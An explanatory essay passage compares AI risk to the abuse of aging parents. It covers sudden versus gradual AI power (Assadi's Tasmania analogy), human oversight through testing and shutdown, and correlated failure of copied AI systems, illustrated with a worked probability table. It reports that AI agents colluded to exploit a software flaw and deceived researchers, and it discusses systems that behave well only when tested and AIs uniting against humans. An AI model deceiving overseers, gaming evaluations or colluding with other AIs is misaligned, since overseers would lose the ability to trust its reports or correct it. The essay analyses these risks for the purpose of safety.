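Assadi's worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers met people with much simpler technology and no shared law. The settlers killed many of them and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He concludes that humans would be in more danger from a separate society of AIs that became powerful suddenly than from AIs that gained power gradually within shared institutions.

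Aging usually resembles the gradual case, because a parent can choose an attorney, write a will and move closer to a trusted child while still able to decide. A sudden stroke removes that chance. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows all the others, because that AI would have nobody to fear.

### Whether anyone could still step in

A doctor or sibling can help a mistreated parent because they don't depend on the abuser. Humans can still play this role with AI by testing systems and shutting them down. Ma reports that Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test models. But such checks can fail. Hinton described how AI agents told to exploit a software flaw worked together and deceived researchers about what they had done. That attack involved hundreds of agents and hit the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

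These checks would be weaker if machines also ran the police, the courts and the banks, because humans would then need machines to investigate other machines. Moravec's police clauses depend on such investigations, which can work only if the investigating machines don't share the fault or the aims of the ones that misbehave.

A reader defending Hanson in reply to Carlsmith argued that AIs need not unite against humans. Clever people could overpower everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as one group. The comparison is less comforting if many of the AIs are copies of one another.

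### Millions of children and one copied system

Surveys of families measure how often millions of separate people do harm, and one person's problem, such as drinking, does not cause the same problem in a stranger. Copies of an AI system, however, can share a flaw that appears in all of them at once.

Suppose 10 million parents each have one helper, and each helper has a 1% chance of doing serious harm in a given year. The table compares separate children, one AI system whose copies all fail together, and five unrelated AI systems that each look after 2 million parents.

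| Helpers | Average number harmed per year | Number harmed in a typical year | Chance that more than half are harmed in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million separate children | 100,000 | About 100,000 | Practically zero |
| One system, copied everywhere | 100,000 | None | 1 in 100 |
| Five unrelated systems | 100,000 | None | About 1 in 100,000 |

The averages are identical, but the risks are very different. Among separate children, the yearly total would rarely stray more than about 600 from 100,000, and 99% of the helpers would still be behaving well. Some of them could take in a neighbor's parent or call the police. With the copied system, all 10 million parents in effect have the same son. Over 50 years, the chance that he harms them all at least once is

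1 − 0.99^50 = about 40%

A good record would also be less reassuring. The copied system would have an 82% chance of harming no one in its first 20 years, so people could easily conclude that it was safe.

Real copies of an AI would meet different people and problems, so they would not always fail together. A flaw might appear in only a few homes at first, and the developer could then correct every copy, which nobody can do with 10 million children. Developers can also test a system thoroughly before they release it, but a system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass.

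Hanson's emulated minds fall between the two extremes. In an interview with MIT IDE, he said most of them would be copies of the best few hundred humans. If there were 300 originals and 1% of people had a harmful streak, three originals would have it on average, and their copies would make up about 1% of the emulated population. But employers would presumably choose the originals for their productivity, and a very productive person may not be kind.

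Moravec's anti-trust clauses matter because if one of the five unrelated systems fails, the other four can still help. Separate ownership alone would not make the systems unrelated, though, because companies that train on much of the same text with similar methods could build the same flaw into all five.
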